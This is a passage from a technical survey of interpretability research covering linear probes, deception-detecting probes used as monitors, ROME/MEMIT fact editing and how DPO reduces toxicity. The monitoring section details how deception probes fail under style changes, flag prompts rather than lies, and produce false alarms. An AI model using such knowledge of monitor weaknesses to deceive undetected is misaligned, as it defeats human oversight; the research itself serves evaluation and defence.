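A model can also use information that a linear probe reads poorly. Huang and Chang (2025) give an example from a vision model, rather than a language model, in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*. They trained a vision transformer to count black shapes in simple artificial images. The transformer divides each image into patches and keeps a vector for each patch. Another vector, the classification token, collects information from the patches, and the model uses this vector to compute its answer.

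Huang and Chang ran the model on two images, one with shapes A and B and one with only A. They copied the middle-layer activation at shape A from the two-shape run into the one-shape run, and the answer changed from 1 to 2. Copying in the other direction changed it from 2 to 1. Shape A looks the same in both images, so its activation must have carried information about the rest of the image. Yet linear probes on shape activations in these layers predicted the total count poorly.

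In the final layers, the pattern reversed. Probes on the shapes predicted the count with more than 90% accuracy, but patching the shapes no longer changed the answer. The architecture partly explains this, because after the last attention layer nothing at a shape's position can reach the classification token.

The middle layers may use something simpler than the exact count. When Huang and Chang copied the activation of one shape from a three-shape image into an image with only that shape, the answer rose from 1 to 2 but never to 3. The activation may therefore signal roughly that other shapes are present, and a probe for that signal might do well. The study, which covers one model and 20 pairs of images, shows that a model can use information related to a variable even when a linear probe for the variable itself does poorly. It does not show that language models do this, although the earlier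 example of two neurons whose signs match or differ shows that they could.

### What a monitor needs

A monitor can use information that the model doesn't use. In the toy network, h3 has no effect on the answer, but a monitor could always read x from it. The monitor would fail if further training stopped h3 from copying x, and the answer would still depend on h1 and h2. A monitor's predictions therefore need to stay accurate when the prompts, the topics or the model change. Xun argues that the high AUROC in *Lagged Coupling* strongly supports monitoring with probes, but the paper tested its probes only on new examples of the tasks used to train them.

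In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) trained probes to tell whether a Gemma 3 model had received an honest or a deceptive system prompt. The probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.998. When the prompts also asked for a style, such as pirate speech or sarcasm, the average AUROC for the 27-billion-parameter model fell to 0.485, about the same as guessing. A probe trained on plain text and four of the styles reached 0.983 on four other styles.

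Kumar attributes the recovery to the more varied training data, but the new probe also read a different layer. At that layer, a probe trained only on plain text already averaged 0.921 on the same four styles. Most of the improvement therefore seems to have come from changing the layer.

It is also uncertain whether these probes detect lying. In 29% to 41% of the examples with a deceptive prompt, the model gave the right answer anyway, and the probe flagged these examples as reliably as the actual lies. The probe may have learned to recognise prompts that ask for deception, which a developer can often see without a probe.

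A probe can fail on deceptive answers even when the truth is still easy to decode. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, trained models on a game in which the system prompt states a secret bit, and the model must tell an ally the true value and a rival the opposite. With allies, the true value is always the required answer, so a probe trained only on those conversations could learn either one. In a Gemma-2-9B model that always lied to rivals, such a probe had an AUROC of 0.006 for the truth when tested on those lies, which means that when it compared a conversation where the bit was 0 with one where it was 1, it nearly always ranked them the wrong way round. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000.

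The low score therefore did not mean that the model had stopped representing the bit. But the second probe had about twice as many training examples, and it needed labelled lies, which a developer may not have before catching the model lying. The probe may also have read a copy of the bit from the prompt rather than something the model computed.

Jayabahu also steered with both kinds of direction in a version of Gemma-2-9B instructed to deceive rivals. When the bit was 1, adding different amounts of the ally-trained direction at layer 32 moved the share of truthful answers to rivals between 16% and 93%. The direction trained on both kinds of conversation was better for reading the truth but moved that share only between 37% and 52%, so a developer who chose a monitor by how well its direction steers would have picked the worse one.

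A single probe may not detect every kind of deception. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, found that the choice of instructions used to train a deception probe explained 70.6% of the variation in its performance. Their best universal probe raised AUROC by 0.032. Choosing the best probe for each type of deception after seeing the results raised it by 0.108, and tests on synthetic data suggested that a developer who knew the type in advance could get a similar gain.

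*Telling FIBS* (2026) reports more encouraging results. Its probes for sabotage and deception outperformed every text-based monitor that saw only the model's actions, and they also worked in settings very different from their training data. False positives remained a concern, and AUROC doesn't show how serious they are because it doesn't depend on how rare deception is. Suppose 100 of 100,000 conversations are deceptive, and a monitor flags 99% of these and 1% of the rest. It raises 99 correct alarms and 999 false ones, so only about 9% of its alarms are correct.

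## Facts rewritten by ROME and MEMIT

After an edit with ROME or MEMIT, a model might answer that the Space Needle is in Paris. It is natural to say that the edit has rewritten the fact. But the model would give the same answer if the edit had left the old fact in place and outweighed it, as the edit in the toy network did. We therefore need to separate three claims about the edited model, because each requires a different test:

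| Claim | What would support it |
|---|---|
| The edited layer returns a new value for the subject's key | Multiplying the new matrix by the key |
| Weights that can produce "Seattle" survive | Disabling the edit, without supplying the old answer, and getting "Seattle" back |
| The model still computes "Seattle" while it answers "Paris" | Finding "Seattle" at work inside a normal run of the edited model |

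For ROME, the claim about the key needs no experiment, because the formula guarantees the new value. The claim about the weights is also partly true by construction, because ROME changes only one matrix. In GPT-2 XL, the other 47 MLP layers and all the attention layers keep their old weights. Only experiments can show whether these weights can still produce the old answer.

The claim about computation is the hardest to test, because undoing an edit does not settle it. In the toy network, the edit connected w to the output unit and left h1 and h2 equal to 1. If the edit had instead connected w to h1 and h2 with weights of −1, both units would equal 0 in wording A, and the network would still give the new answer. Cutting the new connections would restore the old answer in either network, even though only the first kept the old information in h1 and h2 while the edit was in place.

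The same could happen in a language model. ROME changes the residual stream at the last token of the subject. Later layers may need the original vector there to look up the old answer, "Seattle", in which case they would stop looking it up while the edit is active and resume when someone removes the edit.

### One mask for thousands of edits

*One Mask to Rule Them All*, published in May 2026, argues that ROME and MEMIT suppress old facts instead of replacing them. Its main experiment looks for a single set of weights whose removal undoes many different edits. The set takes the form of a mask K, a matrix of zeros and ones with the same shape as the edited matrix Ŵ:

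masked matrix = Ŵ ⊙ K

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying matching entries. A one keeps a weight, and a zero removes all of it, including the part that was there before the edit.

The researchers trained the mask on 3,000 ROME edits from CounterFact, a dataset that pairs each fact with a false alternative. Each edit has its own matrix. They put these matrices into the model one at a time, applied the same mask to each, and adjusted only the mask. They trained it to make the old answer about 20 times as probable as the new one while removing at most 10% of the layer's weights. Training also kept the model's predictions close to those of the unedited model.

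For MEMIT, they edited 1,000 facts at once and trained a mask on the last edited layer only. They then tested both masks on edits of other facts. A reversal means the masked model gives the old answer a higher probability than the new one. Top-1 overlap is the share of prompts on which the masked and unedited models have the same most probable next token.

| Method and model | Weights removed from the layer | Reversal, training facts | Reversal, unseen facts | Top-1 overlap, unseen facts |
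|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 83% | 82% | 77% |
| ROME, LLaMA-3.2 (3B) | 10.0% | 90% | 79% | 72% |
| ROME, Qwen-2.5 (7B) | 15.3% | 87% | 68% | 66% |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 82% | 74% | 78% |
| MEMIT, LLaMA-3.2 (3B) | 8.8% | 87% | 78% | 65% |
| MEMIT, Qwen-2.5 (7B) | 7.9% | 88% | 70% | 60% |

Without the mask, the edited models preferred the old answer in at most 7.2% of cases.

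For GPT-2 XL, the reversal may be more complete than the 82% score suggests, because an unedited model sometimes prefers the false alternative too. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) found that, before any edit, GPT-2 XL preferred the false alternative for 22% of 2,000 CounterFact facts, and LLaMA-3.2 (3B) for 11%. If the same rates hold here, undoing every edit perfectly would give scores of only about 78% for GPT-2 XL and 89% for LLaMA-3.2.

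A damaged model that had lost both answers would score about 50%. In a further test on ten kinds of fact that were absent from the training data, such as a new relation between people and places, the ROME mask reversed 77% of the edits in GPT-2 XL but only 59% in LLaMA-3.2, which is not far above 50%.

### Where the old answers come from

A mask for one GPT-2 XL layer has about 10 million entries, enough to store the answers to thousands of questions, so the old facts could have come from the mask instead of the model. The results on unseen facts count against this, especially for ROME in GPT-2 XL, where reversal fell by only one point. For ROME in Qwen-2.5, reversal fell from 87% to 68%, so some of the success on training facts may be memorisation. The mask could also have learned to favour common answers, since the 1,700 test facts have only 204 different old answers, but that preference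 alone would not match answers to the right subjects.

The old answers therefore come mainly from the weights that the mask leaves in place. Another experiment supports this without using the old answers. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, split each edited matrix into a sum of rank-one matrices and removed the largest, because earlier research had found that edits are concentrated there.

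After 100 ROME edits, GPT-2 XL predicted the same next token as the unedited model on 21% of the edited facts. Removing the largest parts of the edited matrix raised this to 95%. In LLaMA3-8B, the match rose from 28% to 79% after ROME edits and from 21% to 61% after MEMIT edits. The procedure didn't need the original weights or answers, so the edited models must still have contained the information needed to produce most of those answers.

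Jiang and colleagues also tried to undo 50 of the 100 edits while keeping the other 50, by shrinking selected entries within the largest parts of the matrix. For ROME in GPT-2 XL, the model returned to its original prediction on 96% of the facts chosen for reversal and kept its edited prediction on 74% of the others. For MEMIT in LLaMA3-8B, the figures were only 59% and 55%. So some edits can be separated from one another as well as from the old facts. This is compatible with a shared mask if each edit depends on some weights that many edits use and some that only it uses.

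### What the mask removes

It is less clear that the mask works by removing the edits. Only 18% of the weights it removes in the ROME experiment are among those that ROME changed most. A simpler method, which removes the 30% of weights with the largest changes, reverses more than 90% of edits in both GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2. The trained mask gets similar results by removing fewer weights, mostly different ones.

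The MEMIT result supports the same conclusion. In GPT-2 XL, MEMIT edits five layers, and the mask applies only to the last. If each layer contributed equally to the edit, removing the last layer's contribution would leave four-fifths of it in place. Either the last layer contributed much more than a fifth, or the mask also counteracts the changes to the other four.

The second possibility is realistic because training rewards any change that makes the old answer more probable than the new one. Suppose the edit adds 4 to the score for "Paris" and the layer's original weights add another 3. Removing part of each contribution could make "Seattle" the more probable answer again without removing the whole edit.

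There is still evidence that the edits have something in common. In GPT-2 XL, the mask concentrates on a few of the layer's 1,600 output dimensions and removes 74.6% of the weights for one of them. The edits had suppressed activity in this dimension, and the mask brought it back towards its original level. Removing the same weights therefore helps to undo many edits, but this doesn't show that each edit works through those weights.

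### Attention after an edit

To see how the edits work, the researchers measured how much each layer's output adds to an answer's logit. At the layer ROME edits in GPT-2 XL, the contribution rose from 0.13 for the old answer in the unedited model to 4.55 for the new answer in the edited one. Later attention layers also contributed much more to the new answer than they had to the old one, while later MLP layers contributed about as much as before. In LLaMA-3.2, the increase in attention contributions came in layers 19 to 21. MEMIT produced a similar pattern, and the masks removed most of the extra attention contributions for both methods.

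*One Mask to Rule Them All* calls this "overattention" and concludes that later layers attend too much to the edited signal, which keeps the old fact from reaching the output. But a head's contribution depends on the vector at the position it attends to, as well as on how much it attends. Suppose a head gives half its attention to the subject. With full attention, the vector there would add 1 to the old answer's score before the edit and 8 to the new answer's score afterwards. The head's contribution therefore rises from 0.5 to 4 with no change in attention.

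A researcher could test this by holding the attention weights at their unedited values, as Tanyel and Ayvaz did with learned directions. If the edit still worked, extra attention could not be the reason. *One Mask to Rule Them All* reports that Pinzheng Wang and colleagues found unusually high attention scores on edited subjects in 2025, but they linked these scores to damage to unrelated facts.

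The comparison also mixes the effect of editing with the effect of confidence. In GPT-2 XL, the old answer had an average probability of 4.5% before the edit, while the new one had 86.6% after ROME and 61.4% after MEMIT. Such a confident answer needs large contributions from some part of the model. A fairer comparison would use facts that the unedited model already states with high confidence.

For LLaMA-3.2, the average probability was 0.002% for old answers and 0.02% for answers that ROME had successfully inserted. Such low values after a successful edit suggest a problem with the measurement, perhaps in how it handled answers of several tokens.

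The similar MLP contributions are weak evidence that the old fact remains active. They show that later MLP layers support the new answer in the edited model about as much as they supported the old answer in the unedited model. To show that these layers still compute "Seattle", we need to measure their contribution to "Seattle" in the edited model.

The study measured this for MEMIT and found that, in GPT-2 XL, the edited MLP layers contributed more to the old answer than they had before the edit. This is the most direct sign in the study that the old answer is still active. But "Seattle" and "Paris" are both cities, and a layer that promotes one may also promote cities in general. Measuring the contribution to a third city, such as "Boston", would help separate the two explanations.

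### Blocking new edits

The researchers also switched the mask on during ROME's edits. The share of successful edits fell from 98% to 38%, so they conclude that ROME needs the masked weights.

The fall suggests that these weights matter, because removing a random tenth of the layer should remove only about a tenth of the change, which would probably leave most edits intact. A random mask with the same number of zeros in each output dimension would be the right control.

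Even so, an edit may not need the masked weights. ROME chooses its matrix Ŵ so that Ŵk = v, without accounting for a mask that later removes some of its entries. Suppose two neurons both have an activation of 1, and their weights must together produce an output of 4. If ordinary text uses both neurons equally and their weights start at 0, ROME sets both weights to 2. If a mask then removes one, the output is only 2. A method that accounted for the mask could set the other weight to 4 and produce the required output.

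### Contexts that bring the old answer back

An edit can also fail without any further change to the weights. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (Xie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) calls an edit superficial if the model gives the new answer to a plain question but returns to the old answer when certain text comes before it. The added text was a short Wikipedia summary about the old answer, the old answer repeated several times, or a question that contained the old fact. For example, if an edit has changed the model's answer for the US president from Joe Biden to Donald Trump, the added question is "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?"

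The table shows how often the old answer became the model's prediction on facts from CounterFact. It includes AlphaEdit, a variant of MEMIT designed to protect other facts.

| Model and method | Wikipedia summary | Repeated old answer | Question with the old fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B, ROME | 55.0% | 61.7% | 38.4% |
| LLaMA3-8B, MEMIT | 52.8% | 40.2% | 37.2% |
| LLaMA3-8B, AlphaEdit | 72.5% | 68.2% | 34.5% |
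| Qwen2.5-14B, ROME | 59.5% | 48.7% | 68.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, MEMIT | 74.2% | 79.5% | 66.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, AlphaEdit | 72.6% | 68.0% | 55.4% |

Xie and colleagues kept only cases in which the old answer had already returned after an edit with ROME, MEMIT or a third method, MEND, so these percentages do not describe edits in general. This selection should make those three methods look worse than the others. Yet AlphaEdit, which was not used to select cases, did worse than ROME and MEMIT in two of the three contexts in LLaMA3-8B, so the weakness is not confined to those three methods.

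To locate the cause, the researchers copied residual stream vectors from a run with the added text into a run without it. In early layers, copying the vector at the last subject token made the new answer less probable. In later layers, copying the vector at the last prompt token made the old answer more probable than the new one.

Xie and colleagues then looked for attention heads in the later layers whose output pointed to the old answer. In LLaMA3-8B edited with ROME, zero ablation of these heads lowered the probability of the old answer from 57.2% to 35.6% and raised the probability of the new answer from 16.5% to 20.7%. The heads therefore account for part of the old answer's return, but it was still more likely than the new answer after the ablation. They conclude that certain heads, and certain directions within their weights, contain the original knowledge.

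The heads could also be copying the old answer from the added text, since the repetition and the question both contain it and a summary about it normally would too. The name mover heads in GPT-2 small would pass the same test because their output also points to a name in the prompt, even though they do not store facts about Mary or John.

One of the study's results makes copying more plausible. Even with the added text, the old answer ranked below the new one at the last subject token in early layers, so the later heads probably did not get the old answer from there. A good control would put a third name in the added text. If an edited model asked about the president said "Barack Obama" after reading about him, that would show how easily context overrides the edit, but not whether the old fact survived.

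A related experiment on unlearning avoids some of this difficulty. Researchers trained LLaMA3.2-3B to refuse questions about particular subjects, then used an automatic search to find strings, which did not have to name the answer, that made it answer again. In selected attention heads, removing the 10% of directions that contributed most to the original answer lowered its probability from 54.0% to 29.0%. This is better evidence that the weights still held the information, although the search had optimised each string to produce that answer. The experiment also tested 50 examples of unlearning by further training, rather than ROME or MEMIT edits.

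### Choosing between the old and the new answer

Some edits change more than the wording of one reply. In *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (April 2026), Gu, Huang and colleagues asked edited models to choose between their original answer and the new one. They call it surface compliance when a model gives the new answer to an open question but does not choose it when offered both.

They edited 1,000 facts in LLaMA-3-8B with three methods. AlphaEdit changes the output weights of MLP layers, as MEMIT does. RLEdit treats a series of edits as a reinforcement learning problem, and UltraEdit, which several of the same researchers developed, is designed for very large numbers of edits. The last column shows how often the model chose the new answer when given a passage that supported the original one.

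| Model | Writes the new answer | Chooses the new answer | Chooses it after the passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 18.1% | 33.7% | 14.0% |
| AlphaEdit | 78.0% | 79.4% | 5.9% |
| RLEdit | 72.5% | 41.9% | 15.9% |
| UltraEdit | 58.5% | 37.3% | 14.5% |

RLEdit and AlphaEdit give similar results when the model writes an answer, but RLEdit has little effect on which option the model chooses. Its gain over the unedited model may not be real, because the unedited model's average ranged from 38% to 51% when Gu and colleagues varied the order of the options, the wording and whether the model could say it was uncertain. They place RLEdit and UltraEdit below the unedited model in their discussion, but slightly above it in their table.

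AlphaEdit's result goes against the idea that such edits can only imitate a new fact in the wording used to train them. Gu and colleagues take it as evidence that AlphaEdit really changes the model's memory. But choosing an option is still output. The old fact could remain intact, because a competing pathway strong enough to override it in both formats would produce the same result.

The passage easily overrides even this edit. After reading the passage, the model edited with AlphaEdit chose the new answer less often than the unedited model did. The passage supplies the old answer, so this result does not show where that answer came from either.

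AlphaEdit also changed earlier layers (4 to 8) than RLEdit and UltraEdit, which changed layers 11 to 15 and 18 to 24. If the model uses different components for open questions and multiple choice, as Elhelo and colleagues' masks suggest, an early edit may affect both formats and a later one may affect only one. But AlphaEdit disturbed unrelated answers the most, moving their log-probabilities by an average of 6.32, compared with 4.71 for RLEdit and 2.46 for UltraEdit. Its edits may therefore seem deeper partly because they are stronger. Running the same method on different layers and at different strengths would help to decide between these explanations.

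### Facts that should change too

If the Space Needle were in Paris, it would also be in France, and a list of towers in Paris should include it. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes two benchmarks for such consequences, MQuAKE and RippleEdits (Roi Cohen and colleagues, 2023). Both test whether a change to one fact carries over to related facts or multi-step questions.

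Edits often fail to carry over to related facts. *One Mask to Rule Them All* attributes this to suppression, in which the old fact remains encoded and the model keeps using it wherever the edit does not block it. But the same failure could occur if the edit had erased the old fact. Suppose a database stores a landmark's city and country in separate fields. Changing the city from "Seattle" to "Paris" leaves the country as "United States", even though no copy of "Seattle" remains.

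ROME's design makes such failures likely. The question "Which country is the Space Needle in?" has the same subject as the edit, so the layer should return roughly the new value. But that value was chosen only to make the model output "Paris", and later layers may not be able to get "France" from it. The question "Which towers are in Paris?" has a different subject and therefore a different key. ROME limits the change for other keys, which helps preserve unrelated facts but also tends to leave implied facts like this one unchanged.

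A failure on implied facts therefore shows that the model's answers are no longer consistent with each other, but not that the model computes "Seattle" while it says "Paris". Success would not prove that the edit had replaced the old fact either, because a strong competing pathway could pass "Paris" on to later steps. The test also has to use implied questions that the unedited model answers correctly. Otherwise, a failure may only mean that the model could never combine the two facts.

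### When a working edit is enough

For a limited correction, such as updating the name of a company's director in a customer service chatbot, a developer can reasonably care only whether the edited model gives the right answer, not whether the old name remains in its weights. The developer can test the questions that customers are likely to ask, a rare mistake does little harm, and the next version of the model can replace the edit.

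Even then, the edit has to work under the conditions of use. Suresh and Hariharan repeated the main AlphaEdit experiments and extended them to more edits and other models. AlphaEdit multiplies each change Δ by a matrix P such that

PK₀ = 0

where the columns of K₀ are keys taken from a sample of facts to protect. For any such key k, the layer's output stays the same, because (W + ΔP)k = Wk. This protects only facts whose keys lie within the directions covered by the sample, and the sample does not grow as the edits accumulate.

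The results confirm the method's high success rate at 2,000 edits. The table shows edit success as the number of edits grows.

| Model | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 99.3% | 49.0% | 69.4% |
| GPT-2 XL | 99.5% | 49.2% | 48.5% |
| GPT-J | 99.8% | 48.3% | 97.8% |
| Llama3.2-3B | 97.5% | 48.2% | 47.5% |

The measure compares only two answers, so random guessing would give a value near 50%. The drop at 5,000 edits may therefore mean that the model had lost almost all of them. But GPT-J's recovery to 97.8% is hard to explain, and Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether it is real or an error in the evaluation. An error could also have affected the very similar values at 5,000 edits.

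Success also depended on the model. With 2,000 edits, AlphaEdit's success rate was 99.8% in Qwen2.5-3B but only 45.3% in Gemma2-2B and 48.9% in Phi3-3.8B. In the original three models, success rates were near 100%, but the edited models often generated incoherent text. A fault in the text-generation code caused part of this, but the problem remained after Suresh and Hariharan worked around the fault. A developer therefore has to read the edited model's text as well as compare the probabilities of two answers.

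Correcting the same facts repeatedly is also difficult. Gu and colleagues used AlphaEdit to insert 1,000 facts, replaced them with false ones, and then inserted the original 1,000 again. The model chose the intended answer 79.4% of the time after the first round, 56.6% after the second and 56.8% after the third. So a fact that changes every year may become harder to edit each time.

It can help that the old fact survives. For example, if an attacker has edited an openly available model to spread a falsehood, a defender wants to recover the original answer. Jiang and colleagues designed their method for this situation, but it only works if the defender knows which facts the attacker changed.

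Changing a model's answer to a direct question is not enough when other answers depend on the edited fact. For example, a medical assistant might give the new recommended dose when asked but still use the old one in calculations. This could be more dangerous than using the old dose consistently, because the correct direct answer would hide the mistake. The developer would have to test the calculations too.

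A changed answer is not enough to show that an edit has removed information, such as a private address or instructions for making a weapon. Someone with access to the remaining weights can try to undo the edit, and someone without access can try to draw the information out with different prompts. Researchers who want to show that the information is gone therefore need to try to recover it, including with methods they did not use to design the edit.

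## Preference training against toxic text

ROME and MEMIT change a model's answers to particular questions and leave most of its weights unchanged. Developers who want to change a general behaviour, such as a tendency to produce insults, usually train the model further instead. In experiments with toxic text, this training made the models much less toxic but hardly changed the weights that promote toxic words. Researchers disagree about how the trained models avoid those words.

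The training method in these experiments is direct preference optimization (DPO), which *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced as a way to train on preferences without reinforcement learning. Each example consists of a prompt and two continuations, one preferred and one rejected. Let P be the trained model's probability for the preferred continuation divided by the original model's probability for it, and let N be the same ratio for the rejected continuation. Training lowers

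loss = −log σ(β log P − β log N)

where σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. At the start, P and N are both 1 and the loss is 0.69. With β at 0.1, doubling the preferred continuation's probability and halving the other's lowers the loss to 0.63. The loss depends only on the probabilities of the two texts, so many different changes inside the model could reduce it.

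### Finding toxic vectors with a probe

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied DPO in GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters and 24 layers. They trained a linear probe to tell toxic comments from harmless ones, using 561,808 labelled comments. The probe's input was the last layer's residual stream, averaged over all tokens, and it classified 94% of held-out comments correctly. To test whether the model uses the probe's direction, they looked for weights that write along it and intervened on them.

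Each MLP neuron has two vectors of weights. Its key vector k determines how active the neuron is, and its value vector v determines what it adds to the residual stream x:

activation m = f(x · k)

neuron's output = m × v

The function f keeps large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns negative ones into small negative numbers. Lee and colleagues selected the 128 value vectors most similar to the probe's direction and calculated which words some of these vectors promote. The top words were mostly swear words, insults and sexual terms, and the kind varied from vector to vector.

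They then subtracted a vector from the residual stream at the last layer while the model continued 1,199 prompts known to produce extremely toxic text. Perspective API, an automated tool, scored the continuations for toxicity. They also measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text, and chose the size of each subtraction so that perplexity was close to its value after DPO.

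| Change to GPT-2 medium | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.453 | 21.7 |
| Subtract the probe's direction | 0.245 | 23.56 |
| Subtract the value vector of neuron 770 in layer 19 | 0.305 | 23.30 |
| Subtract the main direction of the 128 value vectors | 0.268 | 23.48 |
| DPO training | 0.208 | 23.34 |

These directions clearly affect toxicity. But the experiment subtracts the same amount at every token, whether or not the neuron is active there, so it doesn't show how much neuron 770 contributes to toxic text in a normal run.

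### Small changes in many weights

Lee and colleagues created 24,576 pairs of continuations for the DPO training. They generated the harmless ones with GPT-2 medium and the toxic ones with a method that uses the probe to steer the model. Training converged after about 6,700 pairs, and by then toxicity had fallen by more than half. For the prompt "Holy", the most likely next word changed from a swear word to "cow", although the swear word remained in the top five.

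Training hardly changed the weights. Every parameter, including the toxic value vectors, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 to its original version. A value vector's direction determines which words it promotes, so these vectors would still promote nearly the same words if their neurons became active. But the toxic neurons had lower activations on average after training.

Lee and colleagues explain this by an "offset", a consistent shift in the residual stream that moves it away from the toxic neurons' keys. The shift comes from many tiny changes to value vectors in earlier layers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that x · k is 0.5 for a toxic neuron whose key has length 1. Another 10,000 neurons in earlier layers are inactive, each with an activation of −0.1, and training moves each of their value vectors by 0.0006 in the direction of k. Then

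change in x · k = 10,000 × (−0.1) × 0.0006 = −0.6

x · k is now −0.1, so the toxic neuron becomes inactive even though its weights are the same. The earlier value vectors move towards k, but the negative activations reverse the sign of that shift, so the residual stream moves away from k. Lee and colleagues found this reversal in GPT-2 medium, where most of the earlier value vectors had shifted in the opposite direction to the stream.

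Lee and colleagues also trained Llama2-7B, whose toxicity fell from 0.359 to 0.138. Each of its neurons' activations is the product of two terms, one of which acts as a gate. Both terms became smaller, while the toxic value vectors again stayed almost the same. But the earlier value vectors did not shift as they had in GPT-2 medium, so the explanation for the lower activations does not fully apply to Llama2-7B. In both models, they found that toxic behaviour can return after training, as we would expect if the old vectors still work.

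### How much the toxic neurons explain

The toxic neurons became less active and the text became less toxic, but the drop in activity may explain only part of the drop in toxicity. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024) measured how large that part is. Andrew Lee is an author of both papers, so this is not a fully independent check.

Yang and colleagues trained four models with DPO and identified the 256 neurons in each whose value vectors were most similar to a toxicity probe. They then went back to the original model and set the activations of these neurons to their average values in the trained model. They measured

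share explained = (original toxicity − patched toxicity) ÷ (original toxicity − toxicity after DPO)

If DPO worked only by making these neurons less active, the share should be close to 100%.

| Model | Original toxicity | After DPO | 256 toxic neurons patched | Share explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 23.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 3.1% |
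| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 2.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 16.5% |

The scores come from a different toxicity classifier, Detoxify, so they are not comparable with those of Lee and colleagues. An earlier version of the paper, *Ablation is Not Enough to Emulate DPO*, put the share at 31.8%. When the selection was limited to neurons that promote recognisably toxic words, the share was 19.7% in GPT-2 medium and below 2% in the other three models.

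The 256 patched toxic neurons account for almost a quarter of the reduction, though they make up only about 0.3% of GPT-2 medium's 98,304 MLP neurons.

The patch also tests only whether the toxic neurons are sufficient for the reduction in toxicity. Like one input to an AND gate, they could produce little of the reduction by themselves and still be necessary for much of it.

### Four groups of neurons

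To find the rest of the effect, Yang and colleagues calculated how much each neuron writes along the probe's direction before and after training. This amount fell for 52% to 58% of neurons, depending on the model, and rose for the others. They divided the neurons that wrote less after training into four groups, according to whether the value vector points towards or away from toxicity and whether the activation was positive or negative before training.

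| Value vector | Activation before DPO | What DPO changes | Share in GPT-2 medium | Share in Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards toxicity | Positive | Adds less toxicity | 6.9% | 25.4% |
| Towards toxicity | Negative | Subtracts more toxicity | 39.1% | 24.4% |
| Away from toxicity | Positive | Subtracts more toxicity | 3.2% | 24.6% |
| Away from toxicity | Negative | Adds less toxicity | 50.9% | 25.5% |

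Before training, neurons in the last group add toxicity because their vectors point away from toxicity and their negative activations reverse those vectors. According to Yang and colleagues, the earlier explanation considered only neurons in the first group.

Patching all four groups into the original models produced 85% to 121% of DPO's reduction. The groups' separate contributions are harder to determine, because Yang and colleagues added them one after another, and a different order could have given each group a different share. In GPT-2 medium, the first group produced 41% of the reduction, and adding the table's fourth group raised this to 98%. In Llama-3.1-8B, the same two groups produced only 12%. Adding the second group raised the total to 41%, and adding the third raised it to 85%.

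The way Yang and colleagues chose the neurons also makes these results look stronger. They selected neurons that write less toxicity, and report that activations fell in those that point towards toxicity and rose in those that point away from it. But the value vectors hardly changed, so a neuron could write less toxicity only if its activation moved in this way. The selection therefore made the pattern almost certain.

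Selection affects the patching result too. If training had moved every activation at random, roughly half the neurons would still have written less toxicity afterwards, and patching only those would probably have made the model less toxic. When Yang and colleagues patched the neurons that wrote more toxicity after training, toxicity in GPT-2 medium rose from 0.545 to 0.853. DPO's effect is the net result of both groups, so patching all the neurons together would be a fairer test of whether the changes in MLP activations explain it.

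Some evidence suggests that the shifts are close to random. The correlation between a neuron's shift and its similarity to the probe's direction was only 0.001 to 0.004, and Yang and colleagues themselves call the shifts "largely random". A slight bias could still have a large effect when added up over hundreds of thousands of neurons, but the correlation gives little direct evidence of such a bias.

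An experiment that used no activations from the DPO-trained models gives better evidence that small shifts can be enough. Yang and colleagues took the 55% of neurons most aligned with the probe's direction, within groups defined only by the original model, and changed each activation by 1% in the direction that should reduce toxicity. This reduced toxicity as much as DPO did in Llama-3.1-8B (0.241 for both) and more than DPO did in the other three models, though the continuations overlapped less with the original Wikipedia text. The experiment shows that many small shifts could produce the whole reduction, but it can't show that DPO works this way, because the researchers chose the direction of every shift.

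All these results also depend on treating toxicity as a single direction. Yang and colleagues also tried three directions in GPT-2 medium, one each for strong swear words, milder insults and sexual terms. About 75% of value vectors pointed towards at least one of these directions and away from another, and the researchers could no longer sort the neurons into consistent groups.

### One bypass or many small shifts

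Both teams found that DPO leaves the old value vectors almost intact and spreads small changes across the network. They suggest that the changes are small because training discourages the model from moving far from its original predictions. Neither team tested this explanation by varying the strength of that constraint.

Lee and colleagues argue that the small changes in GPT-2 medium add up to one shift that keeps the toxic neurons from becoming active. Yang and colleagues instead attribute most of the reduction in toxicity to the other neurons, which each write slightly less toxicity or slightly more against it. The first account resembles turning off h1 and h2 in the toy network, while the second resembles leaving them on and outweighing them.

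The two accounts may partly describe the same change. The offset stays in the residual stream past the toxic neurons and reaches the output, where it can make toxic words less likely even if no toxic neuron responds to it. In that case, Lee and colleagues could be right that the stream shifts and still overestimate how much of the benefit comes from bypassing the toxic neurons. The low shares in the patching experiment fit this reading, especially in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B.

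The distinction matters for anyone who wants to remove the behaviour more thoroughly. If a few hundred neurons produced most of the toxic text, deleting them might be enough, but Yang and colleagues' evidence suggests that changing only those neurons would leave most of the toxicity in place.

### Later studies and larger models

As of October 2026, no one appears to have independently replicated either account on larger models. The largest model in the two studies has 8 billion parameters. Three later studies address related questions, using models with at most 3 billion parameters.

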